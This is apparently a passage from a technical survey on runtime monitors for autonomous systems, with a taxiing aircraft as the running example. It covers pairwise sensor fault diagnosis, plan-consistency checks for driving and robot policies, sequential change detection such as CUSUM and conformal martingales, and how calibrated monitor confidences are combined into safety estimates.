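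Their theorem covers tests that each compare two possible faults. A test must pass if neither fault is present and fail if exactly one is. If both are present, it may do either, because two wrong outputs can match. With N possible faults, the system is κ-diagnosable if:

- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- Every fault is covered by at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, and every set of N − 2κ + q faults, more than q faults outside the set share a test with one inside it.

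Suppose the aircraft has three position readings, from the camera, a lidar and the satellite receiver, and compares every pair. Since N is 3, κ can be at most 1. Each reading takes part in two tests, which satisfies the second condition. For κ = 1, q can only be 0, so the sets in the third condition contain a single fault, and each shares tests with the two others. The aircraft can therefore identify any single faulty reading:

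| Faulty readings | Camera–lidar | Camera–satellite | Lidar–satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Satellite | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and satellite | Fail | Fail | Pass or fail |
| All three | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

Two simultaneous faults can make a working sensor look faulty. Suppose the lidar and the satellite receiver locate the centreline using the same outdated airport map. They agree on the wrong position, so the results are the same as if the camera were faulty. A majority vote would then discard the camera's reading, which is the only correct one.

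The theorem also requires that a single fault fail its tests every time. With a tolerance of 2 m, only errors above 3 m are certain to do so. The aircraft may therefore not detect or identify a camera error of 2 m, even though that error breaks the perception contract.

Antonante and colleagues tried the approach on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. They compared the obstacles reported by each pair of sources among the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software. Each of the six pairs had one test for missed or invented obstacles, one for positions more than 2.5 m apart and one for different classes, for a total of 18 tests. If the tests met the theorem's conditions, the system was guaranteed to identify up to three simultaneous faults. If a test could also pass with only one of its faults present, that number dropped to zero.

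Real tests make mistakes, so one version of the monitor learned each test's detection and false-alarm probabilities and then looked for the most likely set of faults. A simpler monitor treated every fault connected to a failed test as present. On 165 test samples, their accuracy was:

| Monitor | Identifying each fault | Detecting whether any fault is present |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely set of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
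| Every fault connected to a failed test | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic monitor was worse at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm, so the simple rule was the better choice here for triggering a fallback. The 93.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. Antonante and colleagues report a recall of 67% for the probabilistic monitor, so it missed about a third of the faults present.

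### Driving models and robot policies

Some newer systems go directly from images to a planned movement, so a monitor has no list of objects to compare, but it can compare plans. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that outputs a short explanation, such as "change lane left", along with a trajectory. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories and checked by hand whether each explanation was safe, logical and true to the scene.

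A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One was an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead that was in fact in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with trajectories that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. If used to detect unsafe trajectories, even a perfect consistency monitor would therefore raise 19 false alarms and miss two unsafe trajectories.

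Automated monitors did worse than that. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 to 0.62 when they received only the trajectory's coordinates. On a bend, ordinary lane keeping can look like a lane change in those coordinates. Adding the position relative to the lane raised the score to between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model made the comparison. Nobody would check the explanations by hand on the road, so a trajectory that follows a false description would pass.

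Robot policies often plan a sequence of H actions, carry out the first R and then plan again. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare the unused end of the old plan with the start of the new one. They average the differences over the H − R overlapping steps and divide by the robot's speed, since a given mismatch matters more during slow, precise work. Robots also change their plans during successful runs, so the monitor smooths the result:

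new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest difference.

This makes the monitor slower to react. If the difference jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score does not pass 0.5 until the seventh new plan.

The check works well for erratic failures but less well when a robot makes a mistake smoothly. Seligmann and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For one policy, the consistency score reached 0.95 on a block task and 0.62 on a drawer task, while a Mahalanobis score on the network's features reached 0.73 and 0.69. They therefore raise an alarm if either score is too high. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), adds a vision-language model that checks the video for lack of progress.

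Checks over time also need a history. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a temporal check had nothing to compare at the first step. It did not reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 for predicting failure until around the twelfth step, when little of the task was left to intervene in. This result comes from one model and one kind of changed condition.

### When agreement is weak evidence

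Antonante and colleagues also simulated a deer crossing the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 s to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 s before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

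The more errors two sources share, the less their agreement shows that either is right. Suppose the taxiing network is wrong on 1% of frames, and on a tenth of those the second source is wrong in the same way. Agreement then lowers the probability of a camera error from 1% to about 0.1%. Removing the second source's other errors hardly changes this figure, because the shared ones remain. Two networks trained on similar data may share many errors, and both might follow the strip of sealant. A satellite receiver would not, so it can be a more useful check than a second, more accurate vision network.

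An independent source can also catch slowly growing errors that look coherent over time. In the earlier case, the camera error grows by 0.1 m per frame and passes 1 m at frame 11. The camera and satellite readings differ by more than 2 m by frame 31 at the latest, so the detection delay is at most 20 frames, half the delay budget. The check needs no heading record.

Rare but real events can violate a plausibility rule. A person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle may appear in the middle of the image at high confidence, which violates the *PerceMon* formula even though the detection is correct. In the size check, a 1.8 m tall person standing on a 1 m high platform would seem to be 3.6 m tall, because the formula assumes the person's feet are on the ground.

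These are false alarms if the monitor is meant to catch perception errors, but ignoring the detection would be worse than a false alarm. Kang and colleagues' library can propose removing a detection that violates a consistency rule, and they use such corrections to relabel training data. A vehicle that applied the same correction while driving could delete a real pedestrian who had been visible for only two frames.

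## Detecting a change in the distribution behind a statistical guarantee

Suppose engineers test the taxiing network on 300 independent frames and the position error never exceeds 1 m. If the error exceeded 1 m in more than 1% of all frames, they would see this result less than 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. They can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error exceeds 1 m in at most 1% of frames. The test no longer supports this claim when frames in service stop following the distribution of the test frames.

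A new mix of familiar images can alone raise the error rate, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. A p-value computed for each image separately would not reveal such a change, so a monitor has to examine the stream of images.

The monitor can use an observable stand-in for the true error by flagging each frame on which the camera and satellite positions differ by more than 2 m. Suppose this happens on 1% of frames in normal service and on 20% after a change. A single flag is then unremarkable, so the event to detect is the rise in the flag rate, and an alarm is false if the rate is still 1%.

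### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary statistical test fixes its sample size in advance. If engineers apply a test with a 1% false-alarm probability to every batch of 100 frames, a five-minute run contains 30 batches and has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Over 100 hours, the test would produce 360 false alarms on average.

Retesting all the accumulated data after every new frame has the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once per sequence, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

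One way to split the 10% among the tests is to give half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The twentieth test then gets only about one ten-millionth, so it needs very strong evidence to raise an alarm. A split that shrinks more slowly worked better but was still weaker than a bound designed for continuous use.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds up evidence frame by frame. Let L be the probability of the new observation after the change divided by its probability before. A flag gives L = 0.20/0.01 = 20, and an unflagged frame gives L = 0.80/0.99 = 0.808. Their natural logarithms are about +3.00 and −0.213. Starting from W₀ = 0, the monitor computes

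Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log Lₙ)

and raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold h. Without the reset to zero, 3,000 normal frames would build up an average balance of −543, and the monitor would need almost 1,300 frames after the change just to get back to zero.

**False alarms.** Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a short proof that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h frames. It can be told as a betting game. Before each frame, a gambler adds a new stake of 1 euro, and the frame then multiplies the value of every stake by L. The total value is

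Rₙ = Lₙ(Rₙ₋₁ + 1).

As long as the distribution has not changed, L averages 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.808 = 1, so the game is fair and the total equals, on average, what the gambler has staked. This is still true when the total first reaches e^h. By then the gambler has therefore staked at least e^h euros on average, which takes an average of at least e^h frames.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule raises an alarm at that moment. CUSUM tracks only the most valuable stake, which cannot exceed the total, so it never raises an alarm earlier and the bound applies to it too. At 10 frames a second, 100 hours is 3.6 million frames, so the bound guarantees a mean of at least 100 hours between false alarms when h is ln(3,600,000), or about 15.1.

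**Delay.** After the change, W increases by an average of 0.2 × 3.00 − 0.8 × 0.213 = 0.43 per frame. This is the mean of log L after the change, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two distributions, in nats. The mean delay is approximately h/D = 15.1/0.43, or about 35 frames.

No other method can do much better. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) introduced the theory behind this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation supplies D nats of evidence on average, and that a mean time to false alarm of γ requires ln γ nats before the alarm. The limit is exact only as γ grows very large, and it applies to the worst case over both the time of the change and the observations before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a milder criterion, due to Pollak, that averages over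 the earlier observations and has a similar limit.

The only ways to shorten the delay are to accept more false alarms or to find a more informative signal. The hallucination study estimated that its signals from a language model had a divergence of about 3.5 nats per word fragment. A camera monitor with an equally informative signal per frame would need only four or five frames to detect the change.

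### How often 35 frames is too late

The mean delay of 35 frames is within the taxiing aircraft's 40-frame budget, but individual runs vary. With h at 15.1, CUSUM raises an alarm after six flags within 19 frames, seven within 34 or eight within 49. Five flags are never enough, because they add up to at most 14.98. If W is zero when the change begins, the monitor would meet none of these conditions within 40 frames, and so overrun the budget, in 33% of runs.

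The formula h/D is also approximate. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) compares theory with simulation for a related test that also uses the probability of a change at each step. In one case, the first-order formula gives a delay of 22.6 observations, but the simulated delay was 27.6. For the flag, the corrections to h/D nearly cancel, and the mean delay is about 36 frames.

Shin and colleagues warn that the false-alarm bound, e^h, can be very conservative for CUSUM. For the flag, a closer calculation gives a true mean time to a false alarm of about 16 times e^h, or 1,600 hours. Engineers who trust the model could therefore lower h to about 12.3 and still average 100 hours between false alarms. This would reduce the mean delay to about 29 frames and the share of runs over budget to 20%.

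The delay also depends on the rate that engineers expect after a change. This table shows a monitor with h = 15.1, designed for a rise to 20%:

| Actual flag rate after the change | Mean change in W per frame | Approximate mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | No steady rise towards an alarm |
| 10% | +0.11 | 140 frames |
| 20% | +0.43 | 35 frames |
| 50% | +1.39 | 11 frames |

A fivefold rise in the flag rate, to 5%, could therefore go unnoticed for a very long time. A monitor designed for a 5% rate would still take about 370 frames on average to detect it.

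Underestimating the normal rate has the opposite effect. If the true rate is 2% rather than the assumed 1%, six flags in a given 19 frames are more than 50 times as likely, and the bound on false alarms no longer applies.

With a mean of 100 hours between false alarms, a five-minute run has only about a 0.1% chance of one, but a fleet of 100 aircraft that each taxi for an hour a day would average one a day. If the threshold is constant, the probability of at least one false alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) controls this probability by raising the threshold over time. It also replaces the mean detection delay with a limit that the detector must meet with a chosen probability, which is closer to what a delay budget requires.

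### What correlation between frames does

The fair-game argument holds only if L averages at most 1 *given everything seen so far*. Independent frames meet this condition if the normal flag rate is at most 1%. Video frames usually violate it, because whatever causes the network to err on one frame is often still present in the next.

Suppose flags still affect 1% of frames but come in bursts of six, because each patch of glare lasts 0.6 s. A single burst adds 18 to W and triggers an alarm. Bursts occur once every 600 frames on average, so the monitor raises a false alarm every minute instead of every 100 hours.

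Using one frame per second would make the observations closer to independent. For the same 100 hours, h could then fall to 12.8, but CUSUM would still need about 30 observations. Collecting them would take about 30 s, which exceeds the 4 s budget.

A better remedy is to model the correlation. The 2012 survey uses two probabilities for each observation given the previous ones, one for before the change and one for after. The long-run average of the logarithm of their ratio then replaces D in the delay formula. If bursts are normal, the second to sixth flags of a burst provide little evidence of a change, and W hardly rises. Engineers need enough data to estimate how long normal bursts last.

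### Betting without known distributions

CUSUM as described needs both flag rates. Other tests start from a weaker assumption and rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro, plays a fair game and can never go into debt. By Ville's inequality, the probability of *ever* reaching c euros is at most 1/c. This is because a fair game cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching c, so c times the probability of getting there is at most 1. A test that raises an alarm at 100 euros therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

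Vovk and colleagues used such games to test *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), this work began in 2003. The method gives each new frame a conformal p-value, using the earlier frames for calibration. If the frames are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes a *conformal test martingale* as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the p-values being independent and uniform.

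*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets that multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The largest possible factor is 1.5, so turning 1 euro into 100 takes at least 12 frames. With these bets and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, a detector set to average 3.6 million frames between false alarms would take at least 35 frames to detect a change, even if every image after the change were completely unlike the old ones. Bets that allow a larger factor could shorten this delay.

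The exchangeability assumption causes several difficulties for the aircraft:

- Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable even when nothing has changed. The gambler can profit from this, and the resulting alarm is false if the event is a change in conditions.
- A run that takes place entirely on a resurfaced taxiway may be exchangeable in itself. The change shows up only if frames from the old surface come first in the sequence.
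- If the network keeps learning during operation, its own updates change the scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines what the guarantee is worth in that case.
- The guarantee of fairness covers only stopping rules that use the p-values. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that the monitor may not look at the raw data to decide when to stop.

*E-detectors* combine fair bets with CUSUM. An e-detector is a non-negative running score. Under every distribution that engineers count as normal, its expected value whenever one stops is at most the expected number of observations so far. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 1/α therefore gives a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/α, by the argument given for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form, which never raises an alarm later than CUSUM does with the same threshold.

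The flag monitor is already an e-detector. The mean of L is at most 1 whenever the flag rate is at most 1%, so the rate can vary from frame to frame and depend on the past, as long as it never exceeds 1% given what has happened so far. A slow drift from 0.2% to 0.8% meets this condition, but bursts of flags violate it.

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so engineers who don't know how large the change will be can average three, designed for flag rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. The average is at least a third of the highest score, so its logarithm is at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, below that of the highest score. If the flag rate rises to 20%, the mean delay is about 38 frames, about three more than with the 20% detector alone.

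As a demonstration, Shin and colleagues monitored the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They required a mean time to a false alarm of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, and assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points. The monitor detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extended the limit on detection delay to unknown distributions. The formula then uses the smallest divergence between the distribution after the change and any distribution that counts as normal. They prove that a detector can reach this limit for changes in the mean of a bounded quantity. The flag is bounded, and the normal rate closest to 20% is 1%, so a detector can achieve the same delay, to first order, as if the normal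 rate were known to be 1%.

### Alarms only for harmful changes

Because novel images do not always cause errors, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the *risk*, which is the expected value of a chosen loss, such as 1 for an error above 1 m and 0 otherwise. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before service, compute an upper bound U on the normal risk from labelled data.
2. In service, update a lower bound on the current risk after each labelled observation. This bound must hold at all times simultaneously, with high probability.
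3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds U plus a tolerance, say five percentage points.

If the two bounds fail with probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The event to detect is a harmful rise in risk, so an alarm about a harmless change counts as false.

One test of the method used distorted images of handwritten digits, with an alarm for a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate that much, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. A second test used photos with three levels of artificial fog, and only the densest fog consistently raised the error rate enough to warrant an alarm.

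When conditions may drift, the method tracks the average risk since the start of the run, which changes slowly. Suppose the taxiing network has an error rate of 1% for 3,000 frames and then 20%. The average passes 6% only after another 1,070 frames, even if the monitor has the exact error rates. Starting a new test at every frame avoids this problem because the newer tests exclude the earlier frames. The guarantee then covers the mean time between false alarms, as with CUSUM, instead of the probability of ever raising one. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the risk rises.

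*WATCH* adapts conformal martingales so that mild changes do not raise alarms. If evening frames become twice as common, for example, each evening frame in the calibration data counts twice when the monitor ranks a new score. The monitor learns these weights during operation. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, starts the adaptation and helps explain alarms. If both martingales grow large, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting. If only the main martingale does, the relation between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed.

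Prinster and colleagues compared this monitor with risk tracking on three datasets, using changes in the relation between inputs and outputs. The table shows the mean delay in observations over 200 trials:

| Dataset | Weighted martingale, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Risk tracking, same limit | Weighted martingale, mean of 20,000 observations to a false alarm | Risk tracking, same mean |
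|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast under the strict limit. Under the looser limit, the difference was much smaller, and on the rental data there was no difference beyond chance. At 10 frames a second, 20,000 observations take only 33 minutes, so false alarms would be frequent, and every method in the table still took at least 10 s to react.

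The main theorem in versions 1 to 4 of *WATCH* also contained an error. The weighted p-values are independent only if each new observation, given the values of the earlier ones, does not depend on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition. They say the case they tested meets this condition and the experiments are unaffected.

### When the true answer comes late or never

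Both risk tracking and *WATCH*'s main martingale need the correct output, or label, for at least some inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late or for only part of the data, but this also delays the alarm. If engineers reconstruct the aircraft's true path overnight from survey equipment, an alarm can protect the next day's flights but not the run in which the change occurred.

Methods that use no labels make other assumptions. Some assume the network is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that such assumptions are hard to validate and may fail precisely when conditions change.

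Some monitors combine a few true labels with many that a second model generates. Suppose the generated labels give an error rate of 4% on a large set of unlabelled frames. On a small labelled set, they give 5%, but the true rate is 7%. The generated labels therefore underestimate the error rate by two percentage points on the labelled set, and the monitor adds this difference to the first figure to get 4 + (7 − 5) = 6%. This correction makes the estimate right on average, however poor the second model is. A better second model makes the estimate vary less, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner.

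In their image test, noise increased gradually and the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones:

| Monitor | Alarm at about | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| True and generated labels | Step 760 | 160 steps |
| True labels only | Step 800 | 200 steps |
| No true labels | No alarm during the test | – |

In a separate test on a question-answering language model, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. The default settings for the delay experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is far too high for emergency braking. Even with these settings, the best monitor needed 160 true labels to raise an alarm after the risk had passed the limit.

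During a run, the aircraft can use CUSUM on the satellite flags, which needs no labels and can react within seconds. Over weeks, it can also use risk tracking on surveyed positions to check whether the 1% claim still holds. If the flag rate rises while the surveyed error rate does not, the satellite receiver is the more likely cause. For example, a new hangar may be blocking its view of the sky. If the surveyed error rate rises without more flags, the satellite comparison is missing the new errors, and lowering the CUSUM threshold would not reliably catch them.

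## Combining several monitors into one confidence

The taxiing aircraft could carry six monitors, each for a different assumption. If any of them can trigger braking, their false alarms add up. If each averages one false alarm in 100 hours, together they would stop the aircraft about every 17 hours. Conversely, two monitors that each give weak evidence of a violation may together justify braking when neither does alone.

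Ruchkin and colleagues therefore have each monitor output a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that its assumption holds. They then combine these numbers into one confidence that the whole proof applies:

1. Divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and verify the system for each box. The boxes for which verification succeeds together form a sufficient assumption.
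2. Find smaller assumptions that monitors can estimate, and write a logical formula over them that implies the sufficient assumption.
3. Build one monitor for each smaller assumption and calibrate it.
4. Combine the outputs with a rule that fits the formula.

The simplest formula joins all the assumptions with "and", but this can be needlessly strict, since some assumptions matter only at certain moments. In their position paper on the underwater vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore switch between two sets of assumptions, depending on whether the vehicle currently detects an obstacle. However, the printed formula swaps "no overlooked obstacles" and "no invented obstacles", so a monitor built from it would not check for overlooked obstacles exactly when the vehicle detects none.

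### Measuring calibration

Suppose a monitor M for an assumption A has only two possible outputs. It outputs 0.9 on 80% of frames, and A holds on 88% of those. It outputs 0.6 on the other 20%, and A holds on 70% of those. Ruchkin and colleagues use three measures of error:

- The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and frequency, E|Pr(A | M) − M|. Here it is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036.
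- The *maximum calibration error* (MCE) is the largest gap, here 0.10.
- The *conservative calibration error* (CCE) is the largest excess of confidence over frequency, or the maximum of p − Pr(A | M = p) over all outputs p. Here it is 0.02, because the output 0.6 is too low rather than too high.

The CCE was introduced because overconfidence can hide a danger, while underconfidence only causes false alarms. A monitor is conservative if its CCE is zero or less.

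A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. In this example, A holds on 84.4% of all frames. A monitor that always output 0.844 would have no calibration error, but it could not help anyone decide when to brake.

To calibrate a monitor, Ruchkin and colleagues replace each raw output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d)).

The parameters c and d are fitted to data that show whether the assumption held. When d = 0, setting c = −1 leaves the output unchanged, while c = −0.5 lowers an output of 0.99 to 0.91. A weight λ determines how strongly the fitting penalises overconfidence, and λ = 0.5 is neutral.

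### Multiplying the confidences

Suppose the aircraft's monitors give a confidence of 0.9 that the position error is at most 1 m and 0.8 that the surface is dry. Steering relies on the error bound and braking on the dry surface, so both assumptions must hold. The product rule gives a combined confidence of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is exact if the assumptions are independent and both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

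For imperfect monitors with an MCE of at most e₁ and e₂, Ruchkin and colleagues prove two bounds under several independence conditions:

- The product's ECE is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂. This bound also requires that knowing the product does not increase either monitor's variance.
- When the product is x, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), where negative factors count as zero.

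If both errors are 0.05 and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ECE is at most about 0.14. The lower bound for a product of 0.72 is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45. With perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound would still be only 0.52.

The bound is this low because the proof uses only the product of the two confidences. If the product is 0.72, each confidence must be at least 0.72, and the proof allows for both being that low at once. The resulting bound on the product's CCE is 0.30, so the product could be considerably overconfident and still satisfy the theorem.

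Using the separate outputs gives a better bound. By the same sum rule that Vin and colleagues use for contracts, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1).

This is 0.70 for the aircraft, or 0.60 after subtracting the two calibration errors. The assumptions need not be independent, but each monitor's confidence must stay calibrated whatever the other monitor reports. For example, when one monitor gives a confidence of 0.9 in the error bound, the bound must hold about 90% of the time whether the other monitor reports a dry surface or a wet one.

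The product theorems also depend on that condition. They require that, once a monitor's output is known, the product gives no further information about that monitor's assumption. But if M₁ is known and nonzero, M₂ can be calculated from the product. In this example, the sum rule therefore gives a stronger guarantee under fewer conditions.

Ruchkin and colleagues also consider four other rules:

- A weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. It suits this task poorly, because confidences of 1 and 0 can average 0.5 although one assumption has certainly failed. Its ECE bound is never below 0.5.
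- The power product raises each confidence to the power of the number of monitors. For two monitors this squares the product, so 0.72 becomes 0.52.
- Logistic regression learns how to weight the outputs.
- A Bayesian rule learns how often each combination of outputs occurs when the assumptions hold.

The last two rules need joint data, meaning records of all the monitors' outputs at the same moments. The other rules let engineers develop each monitor separately.

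### From assumptions to safety

The combined confidence c estimates whether the assumptions hold, but engineers want to know whether the system will stay safe. If the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety. If they fail, the system may still be safe, with some probability r. When c is perfectly calibrated and r does not depend on it,

Pr(safe) = c + (1 − c)r.

For c = 0.72, the probability of safety is 0.77 if r is 0.18 and 0.97 if r is 0.9. The confidence is never higher than the probability of safety, whatever r is, which is why the bound on overconfidence needs so few conditions. If the formula is sufficient for safety, the CCE for predicting safety is at most the CCE for the assumptions.

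Calibration to safety also requires r to be small, because harmless violations make the confidence too low. The theorem for the ECE therefore adds two terms, r₁ and r₂, to the ECE for the assumptions. Each term bounds the probability that a run is safe, r₁ for runs that the model cannot produce and r₂ for runs that the model can produce but that violate the assumptions.

Neither theorem covers assumptions that nobody wrote down. With a remounted camera, the confidence could be 0.99 while the aircraft steers by wrong positions.

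### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. Each had two assumptions joined by "and".

The mountain car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must first build speed on the opposite slope. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption limits the starting position and sensor noise to combinations for which verification succeeded. Its monitor simulates many such combinations and weights them by how well they match the observations. The other assumption is that the car moves as the model predicts on the gentler of two possible hills. ModelGuard checks this against the last six observations. The team collected 2,002 runs.

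The underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 s. It starts 12 to 22 m away and heads towards the pipeline, so it must turn sharply. There are 194 runs. On average, a fin sticks in a third of runs and limits the turn. One monitor estimates whether the current position and heading are in the verified region, and ModelGuard again checks the dynamics.

In the table, AUC is the AUROC for telling moments with a safe outcome from moments with an unsafe one. All the figures are for predicting safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into halves for tuning and testing:

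| Rule | Car: AUC | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Vehicle: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Dynamics monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
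| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The product clearly improved on the better single monitor for the car, but only slightly for the vehicle. Joint data helped the Bayesian rule a great deal for the vehicle. For the car, however, the product separated safe from unsafe outcomes better than either learned rule.

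When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe in 18% of cases and the vehicle in 6%. Violations therefore predicted danger well, partly because the experiments used serious ones, such as a steeper hill or a stuck fin. A damp taxiway would often be harmless, so the same method would raise more false alarms about unsafe outcomes for the aircraft.

### Where conservative tuning failed

Ruchkin and colleagues then raised λ to 0.8 to penalise overconfidence more. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the product's CCE fell from 0.18 to −0.08. However, its ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.31 because the confidence now understated safety. The AUC hardly changed, so the tuning changed the calibration without making the monitor better at distinguishing safe moments from unsafe ones.

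For the car, the CCE of both the product and the squared product stayed at about 0.17 to 0.18. The dynamics monitor became more cautious on average, but its outputs of 0.9 or more became less conservative. Squaring hardly lowers such values. For example, 0.97 falls to 0.94. With neutral tuning, the squared product was already most overconfident between 0.9 and 1, where the car was safe only about 73% to 83% of the time. A threshold that accepts any confidence above 0.9 would rely on these outputs. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning instead of the final judgement on safety.

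Logistic regression did become more conservative on both systems. Its CCE for the car fell from −0.02 to −0.24.

### Dependence between assumptions

Ruchkin and colleagues describe their independence condition as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. For two assumptions joined by "and", however, a shared cause makes the product of their confidences too low. Suppose the aircraft's position error exceeds 1 m only on wet surfaces, and the confidences are 0.9 that the error is within 1 m and 0.8 that the surface is dry. Both assumptions then hold with a probability of 0.8, which is more than the product of 0.72. The probability is lowest, at 0.70, if the two assumptions never fail together. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the combined probability by at most 0.02 in this example, as long as each confidence stays calibrated given the other.

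A shared cause of failure is much more dangerous in a formula with "or". Suppose the aircraft needs only one working position source and can tell which one to trust. The confidences are 0.9 for the camera and 0.8 for the satellite receiver. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If the receiver also fails whenever the camera does, that probability drops to 0.90, and the probability that both fail is five times as high.

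The formal condition for the product theorems is also hard to meet, because it requires the assumptions to be independent *given the product*. Suppose two monitors' outputs have a product of 0.3, and that they are 1 and 0.3 half the time and 0.3 and 1 the other half. If the monitors are perfectly calibrated, each assumption holds 65% of the time in these cases, so independence would mean that both hold 42% of the time. Both actually hold 30% of the time, so the condition fails even though the product is exactly right.

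The theorems also cover only two assumptions, whereas the position paper lists six. The sum rule extends to n monitors by adding their confidences and subtracting n − 1. Six confidences of 0.95 give a bound of 0.70, close to their product of 0.74. But the calibration errors also add up, so an error of 0.05 in each monitor would lower the bound to 0.40.

### Calibration for the wrong conditions

A monitor's calibration depends on how common assumption violations are. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor of the underwater vehicle's fin on runs in which the fin sticks a third of the time. When the monitor outputs 0.6 on such runs, the fin works 60% of the time. If the fin sticks in only one run in 1,000 in service, and the readings otherwise look the same, it works more than 99.8% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.6. The monitor would therefore raise many false alarms.

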